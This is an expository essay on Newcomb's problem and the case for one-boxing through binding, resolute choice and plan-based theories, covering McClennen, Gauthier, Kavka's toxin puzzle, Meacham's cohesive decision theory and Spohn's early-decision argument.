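# Resolute choice and functional decision theory: the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the objections to it

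## Newcomb's problem and what it means to bind oneself to a plan

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) presented it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. They have disagreed about it since, mostly over whether to accept evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT). A smaller group of writers gives an answer that relies on neither theory. They hold that a rational agent does what a good plan, made before the problem arose, would have required. Their difficulty is explaining why such a plan should still count at the moment of choice, and why it should count even if nobody made it.

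In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving it empty otherwise. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this. Nozick asks the reader to imagine "enormous confidence" in the predictor; Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 99%. Dollars here stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome.

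| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure is $1,000 larger, so whatever the predictor did, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, and this is the dominance argument for taking both.

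Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the state of the world is independent of the act, and in Newcomb's problem that condition is ambiguous. The agent's choice has no causal influence on the forecast, which was made in the past, but it is excellent evidence about what the forecast was. EDT and CDT disagree about which of these facts matters.

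(Not every two-boxer leans on dominance. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject even the causal version of the principle as false and argue for two-boxing from a different one, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.)

### The two standard theories

Both theories direct the agent to the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. They disagree about the weights. Let K stand for a possible state of everything that the act does not causally influence. Here that comes down to two possibilities, a full opaque box and an empty one. For an act A:

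EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · u(K and A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) · u(K and A)

The sums run over the states K, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent does A. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) presents the formulas side by side in this way, but includes a further sum over the things that the act does influence. That sum is unnecessary in Newcomb's problem because the act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff.

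Suppose that the predictor is right with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses. EDT then gives:

V(one box) = 1,000,000r

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000r is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when r is greater than 0.5005. An evidential decision theorist will therefore leave the $1,000 behind even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000 in their treatment of EDT.) The exception is an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes. She gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which leaves its conditional expected payoff undefined, so she two-boxes.

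For CDT, write p for the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The same p goes into both calculations, since neither act can fill or empty the box:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing for every value of p, the probability that the opaque box is full. A causal decision theorist who follows this reasoning will realize that the predictor could follow it too, conclude that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, and still take both boxes.

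The CDT calculation does not include the accuracy r, so taking both boxes is still the rational choice under CDT even if the predictor is infallible. Some philosophers find this hard to accept because, they say, if the forecast is certain to be right, the agent is choosing between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel replies that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

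Isaacs and Levinstein point out that if you want to know how well you would do by performing an act, it seems natural to look only at the possibilities in which you perform it, which leads to Pr(K | A). It can seem just as natural to hold fixed whatever you can't control, which leads to Pr(K).

### When both boxes are transparent

A variant of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher shows that one-boxing is not unique to EDT. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

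Under CDT, the only change is that p is now 1, and two-boxing still wins by $1,000. EDT now recommends two-boxing as well. The agent can see the million, so the probability that the box is full is 1 whichever choice she supposes she makes. V(one box) is therefore $1,000,000 and V(both boxes) is $1,001,000. The correlation between her choice and the contents, which favored one-boxing in the opaque case, no longer affects the calculation, because her choice gives her no new evidence about the contents. If she had seen that the second box was empty, she would also have taken both, for $1,000 rather than nothing.

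A competent predictor will foresee this, so followers of both theories will nearly always find the second box empty, while someone who would leave the $1,000 will nearly always find it full.

The italicized condition in the set-up, that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do in front of two full boxes, avoids a problem with an older version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Meacham (2010) discusses in *Binding and Its Consequences*. In that version, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. But an agent who can see the contents could take both boxes if the million is there and only the empty one if it is not, which would make any forecast about her false. Meacham therefore has to exclude such agents from the problem.

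Anyone who would still take one box here needs a reason that neither formula supplies, and many people seem to think they have one. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their argument also covered the transparent case. They thought that *committing* to one box would make it likely that the million goes in. The evidence is anecdotal, but the students' reason concerns an act that comes before the choice of boxes.

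Even an evidential decision theorist can want a way to bind herself to a plan. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and that the predictor has very likely foreseen this. If she doesn't see them, she will take one box and probably find $1 million in it. So under EDT she pays the dollar. She would rather keep it and commit her later self to taking one box whatever she sees, but she has no way to do that in this case.

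### Binding

The standard treatment of such commitments is *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), a paper about puzzles with infinitely many choices. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whichever piece she is offered, taking it does no harm if she takes only finitely many of the others, and if she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have it. So she should take each piece, provided that her choice about it doesn't influence her choices about the rest. She then takes them all and is expelled, although she made no mistake at any step.

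Eve might resolve at the start to take a million pieces and then stop. If she can *bind* herself, fixing this plan irrevocably so that she makes no further decisions, she keeps the Garden and gets her million pieces of apple. If she remains free to revise the plan, then after the millionth piece she will have the same reason to take the next one as she had before. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that revisable plans do not help her at all. They think rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but that an agent who ends up badly off because she lacks this ability has not been irrational.

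They describe the capacity as, for example, the ability to form a plan and turn oneself into someone "who will unreflectively follow it". Schwarz argues that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who has bound herself to one box does not *decide* to take one box when the time comes, because she has turned her later self into an automaton that executes the plan. A rational agent might therefore one-box without rationally choosing to.

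Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding." It might give the agent an extra option, an act available now that leads directly to the outcome of a whole course of action. Or it might be a kind of willpower, the ability to carry out whatever she has planned. He argues that Arntzenius and his co-authors must mean the extra option, because willpower would not help an agent who follows EDT or CDT. If her plan agrees with her theory at every step, she would carry it out anyway, and if it departs from the theory at some step, she stops following the theory by carrying it out. So anyone who thinks it is rational to stick to a plan with no binding to enforce it must revise the account of what is rational at the later step.

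### Before and after the prediction

How much of this is relevant to Newcomb's problem depends on when the agent learns of the problem and what she can do at that point. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast on Tuesday and the agent chooses on Wednesday.

Suppose first that she hears about the whole arrangement on Monday, before the forecast is made, and can bind herself. There is hardly any dispute that a causal decision theorist should then bind herself to one box, because her act will influence the forecast. With a 99% accurate predictor, her expected payoff is $990,000 if she binds herself and $11,000 if she stays free and takes both boxes, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that followers of both CDT and EDT would also commit themselves in advance in the transparent version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a milder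 form of the causal theorist's concession, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act it later leads to is irrational.

If she hears about the problem on Monday but has no way to bind herself, she can still plan to take one box, and may do so sincerely. On Wednesday she is free to reconsider, she can no longer influence the contents of the box, and the causal comparison favours taking both by $1,000. In the transparent version the evidential comparison does too. If she will take both for that reason, a good predictor knew it on Tuesday and her plan has gained her nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues do allow for something between a revisable plan and an irrevocable one. They hold that if forming an intention would make a person more likely to act on it later, and so to win a prize, it is irrational not to form it. But this concerns only what she should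 do on Monday. The dispute is over whether having adopted a good plan gives her any reason on Wednesday to carry it out.

In most versions of the problem, the agent is in a worse position than this, because she first hears of the predictor on Wednesday, when the boxes are already in front of her. She has made no plan and has missed any chance to bind herself. Meacham describes a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. In this case, even unlimited power to bind herself would not help a causal decision theorist, because nothing she ever does can influence the forecast. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Anyone who appeals to a plan to defend one-boxing here must say that a plan can guide the agent even though she never adopted it.

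Some philosophers think that the uncontroversial case decides the other two. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Causal decision theorists deny that this follows, because the agent's choice on Monday whether to bind herself influences the forecast, while her choice between boxes on Wednesday does not. They see no inconsistency in recommending that she bind herself to one-boxing on Monday but rejecting one-boxing on Wednesday.

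An evidential one-boxer takes one box because doing so is evidence that the box contains the money, and she loses that reason once she can see inside. A plan-based one-boxer takes one box because doing so was part of the best plan before the forecast. She may have made that plan herself or, in one such theory as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, she need only be someone who would have wanted to bind herself to it. Her reason is the same whether the box is opaque or transparent.

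## Resolute choice, or carrying out the plan one has made

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen argues that a plan should still count at the moment of choice, because the agent made it on good grounds and can rationally act on that. He calls this resolute choice. When the time comes, a resolute chooser is still free to abandon her plan, but she decides to carry it out.

### Three ways through a decision tree

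McClennen compares resolute choice with myopic and sophisticated planning, and finds the distinction between the latter two in an article by the economist Robert Strotz (1956). An example with invented numbers shows how the three differ. At six o'clock Ann decides whether to go to a party. If she goes, she will decide at ten whether to leave or to stay until two. She has work in the morning, so at six she most wants to go and leave at ten. By ten, with the party going well, she will prefer to stay.

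| Ann's evening | Value to her at six | Value to her at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | (no longer possible) |
| Go, and leave at ten | 8 | 4 |
| Go, and stay until two | 2 | 7 |

If Ann is a *myopic* chooser, she picks the plan that looks best at six and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. She goes to the party meaning to leave at ten. At ten she compares 4 with 7 and stays. She has had the worst of the three evenings, judged by what she wanted at six.

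If she is a *sophisticated* chooser, she reasons backward from the end of the tree. She foresees that at ten she will stay, so she rules out the plan "go, and leave at ten". Her remaining options are staying home, worth 5, and going and staying past ten, worth 2, so she stays home.

A *resolute* Ann goes to the party and leaves at ten because that was her plan. She gets the evening worth 8, which the other two Anns wanted but did not get.

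To do this she has to give up a principle called *separability*. Adrian Piper, who discusses McClennen in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, describes it as treating each choice in a sequence as though it were the first. Someone who arrived at the party at ten with Ann's ten o'clock preferences and no plan would stay until two. Separability requires Ann to do the same, since she has the same options and preferences. The resolute Ann leaves, though she differs from the newcomer only in having made a decision four hours earlier.

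The other two styles of choice keep separability, but both have awkward results. The myopic Ann fails to do what she planned. The sophisticated Ann does what she planned, but her plan depends on whether she can settle the evening all at once. If she were offered a single choice among the three evenings at six, she would pick the one worth 8, but when she is offered the same choices one at a time, she gets the one worth 5. McClennen thinks that separability is the principle to drop, for a practical reason. He writes in the book that he wants rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability" (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*).

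Ann's case is not a clean test of this because her preferences change. If Ann is resolute, she does better by her six o'clock standards and worse by her ten o'clock standards, and someone could reasonably ask why the earlier standards should take priority. In the cases that resemble Newcomb's problem, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described one of these cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) works through it in detail. Parfit's car has broken down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around will take him home for a reward, which Parfit can pay only once he gets there, and Parfit is hopeless at lying. He cares only about getting home and keeping his money, he can't bind himself to pay, and the driver has no way to make him. Greene sets the reward at $1,000 and the value of the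 rescue at $1,000,000, and supposes that someone who would pay has a 90% chance of rescue and someone who wouldn't has a 10% chance.

If Parfit is a sophisticated chooser, he thinks ahead to when he is home. Paying will then cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so he expects not to pay and can't sincerely promise to. His expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000. If he is a resolute chooser, he compares whole plans. Promising and then paying has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $999,000, or $899,100. He adopts that plan and pays if the driver takes him home.

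A myopic hitchhiker honestly believes that he will pay, so he doesn't blush as a liar would. A driver who could only detect lies would take him home and not get paid. Greene concludes that the hitchhiker's beliefs, intentions and dispositions matter to a driver only as evidence of whether he will pay. People who always do what is best at the time get into trouble because others can predict them. The case therefore has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb. In each, the agent can see that he has already received the large benefit, he received it because someone predicted that he would give up the small one, and CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000.

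Greene thinks such cases are common, and that people even face them alone. He describes a runner who can't get himself out of the door for his usual four laps, so he offers himself a deal to run only three. If he predicts that after three laps he will judge it best to run the fourth, the deal won't motivate him and he will get no exercise, so he needs to be someone who will stop at three.

### Judging dispositions first

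David Gauthier came to a similar view by studying cooperation. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asks first which dispositions are rational, and only then which acts are. As Greene quotes him, a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as he would get with any other disposition. If a disposition passes this test, it is rational to act on it, even when some other act would yield more utility.

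Gauthier's favorite illustration is a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's, so he would get help first and return it later. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he has no particular affection for his neighbor. Suppose, using numbers from a diagram in Gauthier's later work, that mutual help is worth 8 to him, harvesting alone 5, and taking help without returning it 10. If he always does what is best at the time, he won't return the help. His neighbor knows this and stays at home, so he harvests alone and gets 5. If he is disposed to return help, his neighbor helps him and he gets 8.

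Parfit (2001) describes an uncomfortable result of judging acts entirely by dispositions. Suppose you regularly threaten to set off a bomb unless I obey you. I can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, a change you would be able to notice. I manage this, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. It was rational for me to acquire the disposition, so on the 1986 view it is rational to act on it by keeping the coconut, even though I will die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

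### Why assurances and threats come apart

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) works out the revision for commitments to particular acts. An act can restrict later ones if the agent could not have performed it while intending not to follow through. Giving a sincere assurance restricts later acts in this way, because nobody can sincerely assure a neighbor of help while intending to withhold it. Buying a plane ticket does not, because people can buy tickets they don't intend to use.

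An agent who has not restricted herself in this way should do what is best at the time. If she has, she compares how well her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if she had made no commitment of that sort. She should keep it if doing so leaves her at least as well off. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she may do whatever is now best.

This comparison leaves out how well she would do by *breaking* the commitment. In Gauthier's example, a buyer offers $100 for something he values at that price, then realizes that the seller would have taken $50. He should still pay, since even at $100 he does no worse than if he had made no offer. But someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow "come what may", forgetting an important interview, should break the promise.

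Gauthier uses another farming story to discuss threats. Two neighbors share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she has to. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops. He stops anyway. In the table, the harvest numbers are Gauthier's and the lane numbers are invented to fit his story.

| Commitment | Value of keeping it | Value if she had never made it | Value of breaking it |
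|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance to return help, after the neighbor has helped | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Threat to abandon the lane, after the neighbor has ignored it | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Keeping the assurance leaves the agent better off than if she had never given it, so she should keep it even though breaking it would benefit her more. Carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so she should not carry it out. The cases differ because people have to honor an assurance when it has worked, but have to carry out a threat when it has failed. A farmer whose neighbor has helped him has every reason to think that his assurance did what he wanted, while someone whose threat has failed learns that making it was a mistake. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out, but he withdraws that defense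 here.

His condition also excludes some useful assurances. Suppose mutual help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, and he will find out which only after his neighbor has helped. On average the exchange is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, more than the 5 he gets alone. But in the unlucky case, returning the help leaves him with 0, less than if he had never given the assurance, so under the condition he should not return it. He can therefore promise only to help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbor, less than the 9 he gets by staying at home, so the deal falls through.

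Gauthier's remedy is to evaluate general policies instead of single commitments. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may cost it more than it gains, but if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy, it should retaliate. This makes many risky assurances and some threats rational again. It does not do so for what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one so disastrous to carry out that the harm would far outweigh everything the policy had ever gained. A rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly work.

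This concession is significant because Gauthier had objected that people who follow the standard view do worse by their own standards than they could. He ends by accepting that his own view sometimes has the same result, and that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in time.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates the question of whether to carry out a plan after you have received its benefit. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow, and he can tell whether you do. The money will be in your account before you are due to drink, and you keep it even if you change your mind.

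A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink tomorrow, because by then the money will have arrived or not and drinking will only make her ill for a day. She therefore can't intend to drink, and she gets nothing. A resolute chooser prefers a million dollars and a day's illness to neither, so she forms the intention to drink and carries it out. Drinking also meets Gauthier's condition, since she is better off keeping to the intention than if she had never formed it.

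Kavka thinks that drinking can't be rational, and his objection applies to resolute choice in general. The plan was worth making because of the effects of making it. By the time the agent has to act, those effects have either happened or not, and the act itself can only leave her worse off. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of intention and planning, also rejects Gauthier's solution, though he thinks that plans often do give people reason to stick to them. One of his tests is whether the agent would be glad afterwards that she had stuck to her plan. Ann would wake up fresh the morning after the party and be glad that she had left at ten. The toxin drinker would be ill in bed and regret drinking, because the money was hers either way.

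Gauthier replies that if drinking is irrational, and you know that you are rational, you can't form the intention to drink. He imagines that you could prove your intention to the billionaire by having yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. Surely, he argues, you would put up with an unpleasant night and a day's illness for a million dollars, so it must be better still to decide to drink and sleep in your own bed. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink", though his opponents think it mad to drink the toxin.

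Kavka can agree with nearly all of this. He can grant that if you could make yourself into a person who would drink, it would be rational to do so, just as it can be rational to take a pill that makes you temporarily irrational. It doesn't follow that drinking is rational. Gauthier spends much of the paper on this reply, which he thinks relies on a false comparison between action and belief. A belief can be useful and still be mistaken, because truth is a standard that does not depend on how anyone reasons. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard of this kind, which his opponent takes to be whether the act makes the agent's life go best from then on. For Gauthier, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the options it opens up and the acts it leads to. He counts an act as rational if a rational way of deliberating would select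 it.

Gauthier admits that his opponent's position is coherent, but argues that a theory on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim is worse than one on which it doesn't, if both are available. His remarks on apocalyptic threats weaken this argument, because they show that his own theory still defeats its aim sometimes, though less often. If the news that a threat has failed can release the agent from carrying it out, why can't the news that the money has arrived release her from drinking the toxin? Gauthier answers that the arrival of the money confirms that the plan was a good one. It does, but it also means that the plan has already served its purpose. Whether that matters depends on whether a reason for adopting a plan is also a reason for each act in it. The toxin puzzle illustrates this disagreement vividly, but neither side can use it to convince the other.

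Greene is sympathetic to Gauthier's project but doesn't think that the toxin puzzle supports it, because the billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem pays for an act. In the toxin puzzle, someone who does what is best at each moment could acquire the intention before midnight, drop it afterwards and collect the million without getting ill. This maneuver isn't possible in Newcomb's problem, because a reliable predictor would foresee the second step. Greene is right about the difference, but his agent needs some way to acquire an intention that she expects to drop. Gauthier argues that a person who understands her situation can't do this just by deciding to.

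### One-boxing when the plan came first

The agent who learns about Newcomb's problem on Monday, before the forecast, and has no way to bind herself can plan to take one box on Wednesday or to take both. If she carries out her plan, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

A sophisticated chooser who follows CDT knows that she will take both boxes on Wednesday. She therefore cannot rely on herself to carry out a plan to one-box, and she expects $11,000. A resolute chooser adopts the one-boxing plan, worth $990,000, and carries it out on Wednesday.

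This argument for one-boxing does not need EDT. Because she keeps her resolutions, what she resolves on Monday can causally influence the forecast. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn argues along related lines that one-boxing and drinking the toxin may both be rational within causal decision theory, and he credits the idea of resolute choice as an influence.

Gauthier's 1994 condition also supports one-boxing here. If she made the plan on Monday and on Wednesday sees a million dollars in the second box, keeping to the plan gives her $1,000,000, while without the plan she could have expected about $11,000. So by this condition she should keep to it, and the $1,001,000 she could get by breaking it is as irrelevant as the 10 the farmer could get by staying at home.

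McClennen's and Gauthier's theories disagree about a harsher version of the transparent problem. Suppose that the predictor fills the second box only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind *whatever they see*, even if the second box is empty. At 99% accuracy, a plan to do that is still worth $990,000 on Monday. If the predictor makes a mistake and the box is empty, McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to the plan and gets nothing. Gauthier's agent takes the $1,000, because keeping to the plan would now leave her worse off than if she had never made it, just as with a failed threat. But because she would abandon the plan in that case, she can't sincerely adopt it on Monday, and the predictor will probably leave the box empty. Making the plan part of a more general policy might help her, provided that the policy has earned her enough elsewhere to cover the loss.

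This application to Newcomb's problem mostly follows Greene's reconstruction. McClennen's early paper, *Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice* (1985), is about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The collection that contains it places it with the papers on cooperation and covers Newcomb's problem in a separate part. Gauthier's *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor* (1989) does address Newcomb's problem directly. From that paper and *Morals by Agreement*, Greene draws the general principle that an agent should perform an act when its time comes if, at some earlier time, following a plan that included the act maximized expected utility. Greene says he has taken some liberties, because Gauthier writes about dispositions rather than plans in *Morals by Agreement*.

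### When there was no plan

An agent who first hears about the predictor on Wednesday never resolved to take one box, so she has no plan to carry out. As Greene points out, McClennen's theory then has the same implication as doing what is best at the time. A resolute chooser who otherwise reasons as a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and very probably gets $1,000. The same happens in the transparent version if nobody warns her. (Chrisoula Andreou calls such cases "Newxin puzzles", a cross between Newcomb and toxin.) So she will treat two identical pairs of boxes differently if she heard about one pair on Monday and the other on Wednesday, which is odd if the reason for one-boxing was the quality of the plan.

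Gauthier's 1994 account has the same gap. On that account, the agent first looks for a past act that restricts her present choice, and if there isn't one, she should do what is best now. She might have adopted a suitable general policy years ago, before the forecast, but most people have not. The principle that Greene draws from Gauthier's earlier work requires only that the plan was best at some earlier time, whether or not she made it then, but it doesn't specify the time. The best plan is to take one box if that time is before the forecast, and both boxes if it is after.

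McClennen noticed the problem. In a footnote that Greene quotes, he leaves open the possibility that an agent who never resolved anything could still take into account what she *would have* resolved to do had she considered the matter earlier, but he does not develop the idea.

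## Acting on the plan one would have made

Several later writers developed theories along the lines of McClennen's footnote. They hold that an agent who first hears of the predictor on Wednesday should still take one box, because she would have planned to, or because in some sense she had already decided to. Meacham gives a formula for the first idea, although his paper is mainly about whether philosophers can excuse a decision theory's bad results by pointing out that the agent could not bind herself.

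### The excuse from binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend EDT and CDT by arguing that Eve loses the Garden only because she can't bind herself, so the fault lies in her situation rather than her decision theory. Meacham generalizes their defense into the *Binding Principle*: if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't state the principle, but they confirmed to Meacham that it is their position.

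Meacham then works out what the principle implies for Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Causal decision theorists reply partly with cases in which followers of EDT also do badly, such as Transparent Newcomb and Arntzenius's series of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox either way, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if she is going to win, and lose $1 than $2 if she is going to lose. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

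An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would avoid both losses. She would commit to one box before seeing the contents, and to the Yankees before hearing from the predictor, so neither case counts against EDT under the Binding Principle. But a causal decision theorist who can bind herself still gets only $1,000 if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. The principle was meant to protect both standard theories, but it protects only EDT from the complaint about riches.

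Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that an agent who can bind herself has options that Eve lacks, so she faces a different decision problem, and good advice to her doesn't make up for bad advice to Eve. He does accept the weaker principle that it would be unfair to blame a particular decision rule for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. To show that this doesn't rescue EDT and CDT, he needs a rule that can keep Eve in the Garden without binding her.

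### Meacham's cohesive theory

The rule he constructs tells an agent, in effect, to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It ranks *comprehensive strategies*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her current utilities and the acts available to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

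CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum runs over all the ways w the world might be. Here iu(w) is the utility the agent initially assigned to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows S. She should find a strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility and perform the act it assigns to her present problem.

The colon in ic(w : S) is a placeholder that can be filled in two ways, giving two versions of the theory. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given that she follows S. In the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if she followed S, holding fixed whatever her following S could not influence.

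Suppose the agent has made no plan and finds the boxes in front of her on Wednesday. In the evidential version, she compares strategies using the probabilities she had at the outset. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, as in the ordinary EDT calculation, so she takes one box. She does the same if the boxes are transparent and she can see the million, because she doesn't use what she sees to rank the strategies. She uses it only to identify which problem she is in, and therefore which of the strategy's acts to perform.

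The causal version also favors taking one box if the predictor examined her during her life, since following a strategy from the outset would influence what the predictor found. If the forecast came before her birth, her strategy can't influence it, so the causal version should favor taking both boxes, while the evidential version still favors taking one. Isaacs and Levinstein's summary of the theory places the imagined binding at the start of the agent's life, before anyone has predicted her choice, so it doesn't determine what she should do when the prediction came before her birth.

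Meacham claims that the Binding Principle is false and that Eve's expulsion and similar results therefore count against EDT and CDT. He thinks this makes cohesive theories, along with Gauthier's and McClennen's, look more attractive by comparison, but he doesn't claim that any cohesive theory is correct. He introduces the formula as a counterexample, explores its merits in a long footnote, and allows that some standard theory may still be the most plausible overall. He also lists one-boxing in the transparent problem, which follows from the evidential version, among the theory's counterintuitive consequences.

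His other example of a counterintuitive consequence seems more damaging. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that if she goes, she will start drinking. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive theory recommends that she go. The myopic Ann made the same mistake when she went to the party without asking whether she would leave at ten. A resolute chooser can at least say that she is able to carry out her plans. Meacham mentions that cohesive theory, unlike McClennen's and Gauthier's views, doesn't require this ability. Yet it ranks each strategy as though the agent were certain to follow it.

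Meacham also answers the objection that an agent has no reason to do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by her current probabilities, he says, the objection assumes that the standard theories are right. A cohesive theory would be justified by giving the intuitively correct advice. That is a fair reply to the objection as stated, but it makes the theory depend on intuitions about cases, which Meacham thinks are mixed.

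### Spohn's early decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues for one-boxing without appealing to initial probabilities. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and still considers himself a causal decision theorist. He objects that causal decision theorists have been using an incomplete account of what causes what.

In the usual picture, the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both affect how much money she gets, and neither affects the other. Spohn adds the *decision*, the state of mind in which she settles on an act and which then causes her to perform it. If the forecasts are reliable, something must cause both the act and the forecast, since neither causes the other. Ellery Eells had earlier proposed that this common cause is some unknown factor that influences the agent's deliberation. He argued that an agent who is aware of her own beliefs and desires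 can disregard this factor, because it influences her act only through them, and so she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests instead that the decision itself is the common cause. Deciding on one box then causes her to take one box and also causes the predictor to put the million in, so an ordinary causal calculation favors that decision.

Spohn illustrates the difference with three stories about smoking. In the true one, smoking causes cancer, and you shouldn't smoke. In the second, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. He agrees with other causal decision theorists that you may as well smoke in this case, since abstaining won't remove the gene. In the third, the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. He says a rational person in this case will not have the desire and so will not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's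 problem resembles the third story and that two-boxers have been treating it like the second.

The argument works best for the toxin puzzle, where the billionaire asks for a decision before midnight. Someone who really decides by then causes both the reward and her own drinking the next day. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hasn't heard of the boxes when the predictor makes the forecast. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He compares her commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held before you considered it. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem.

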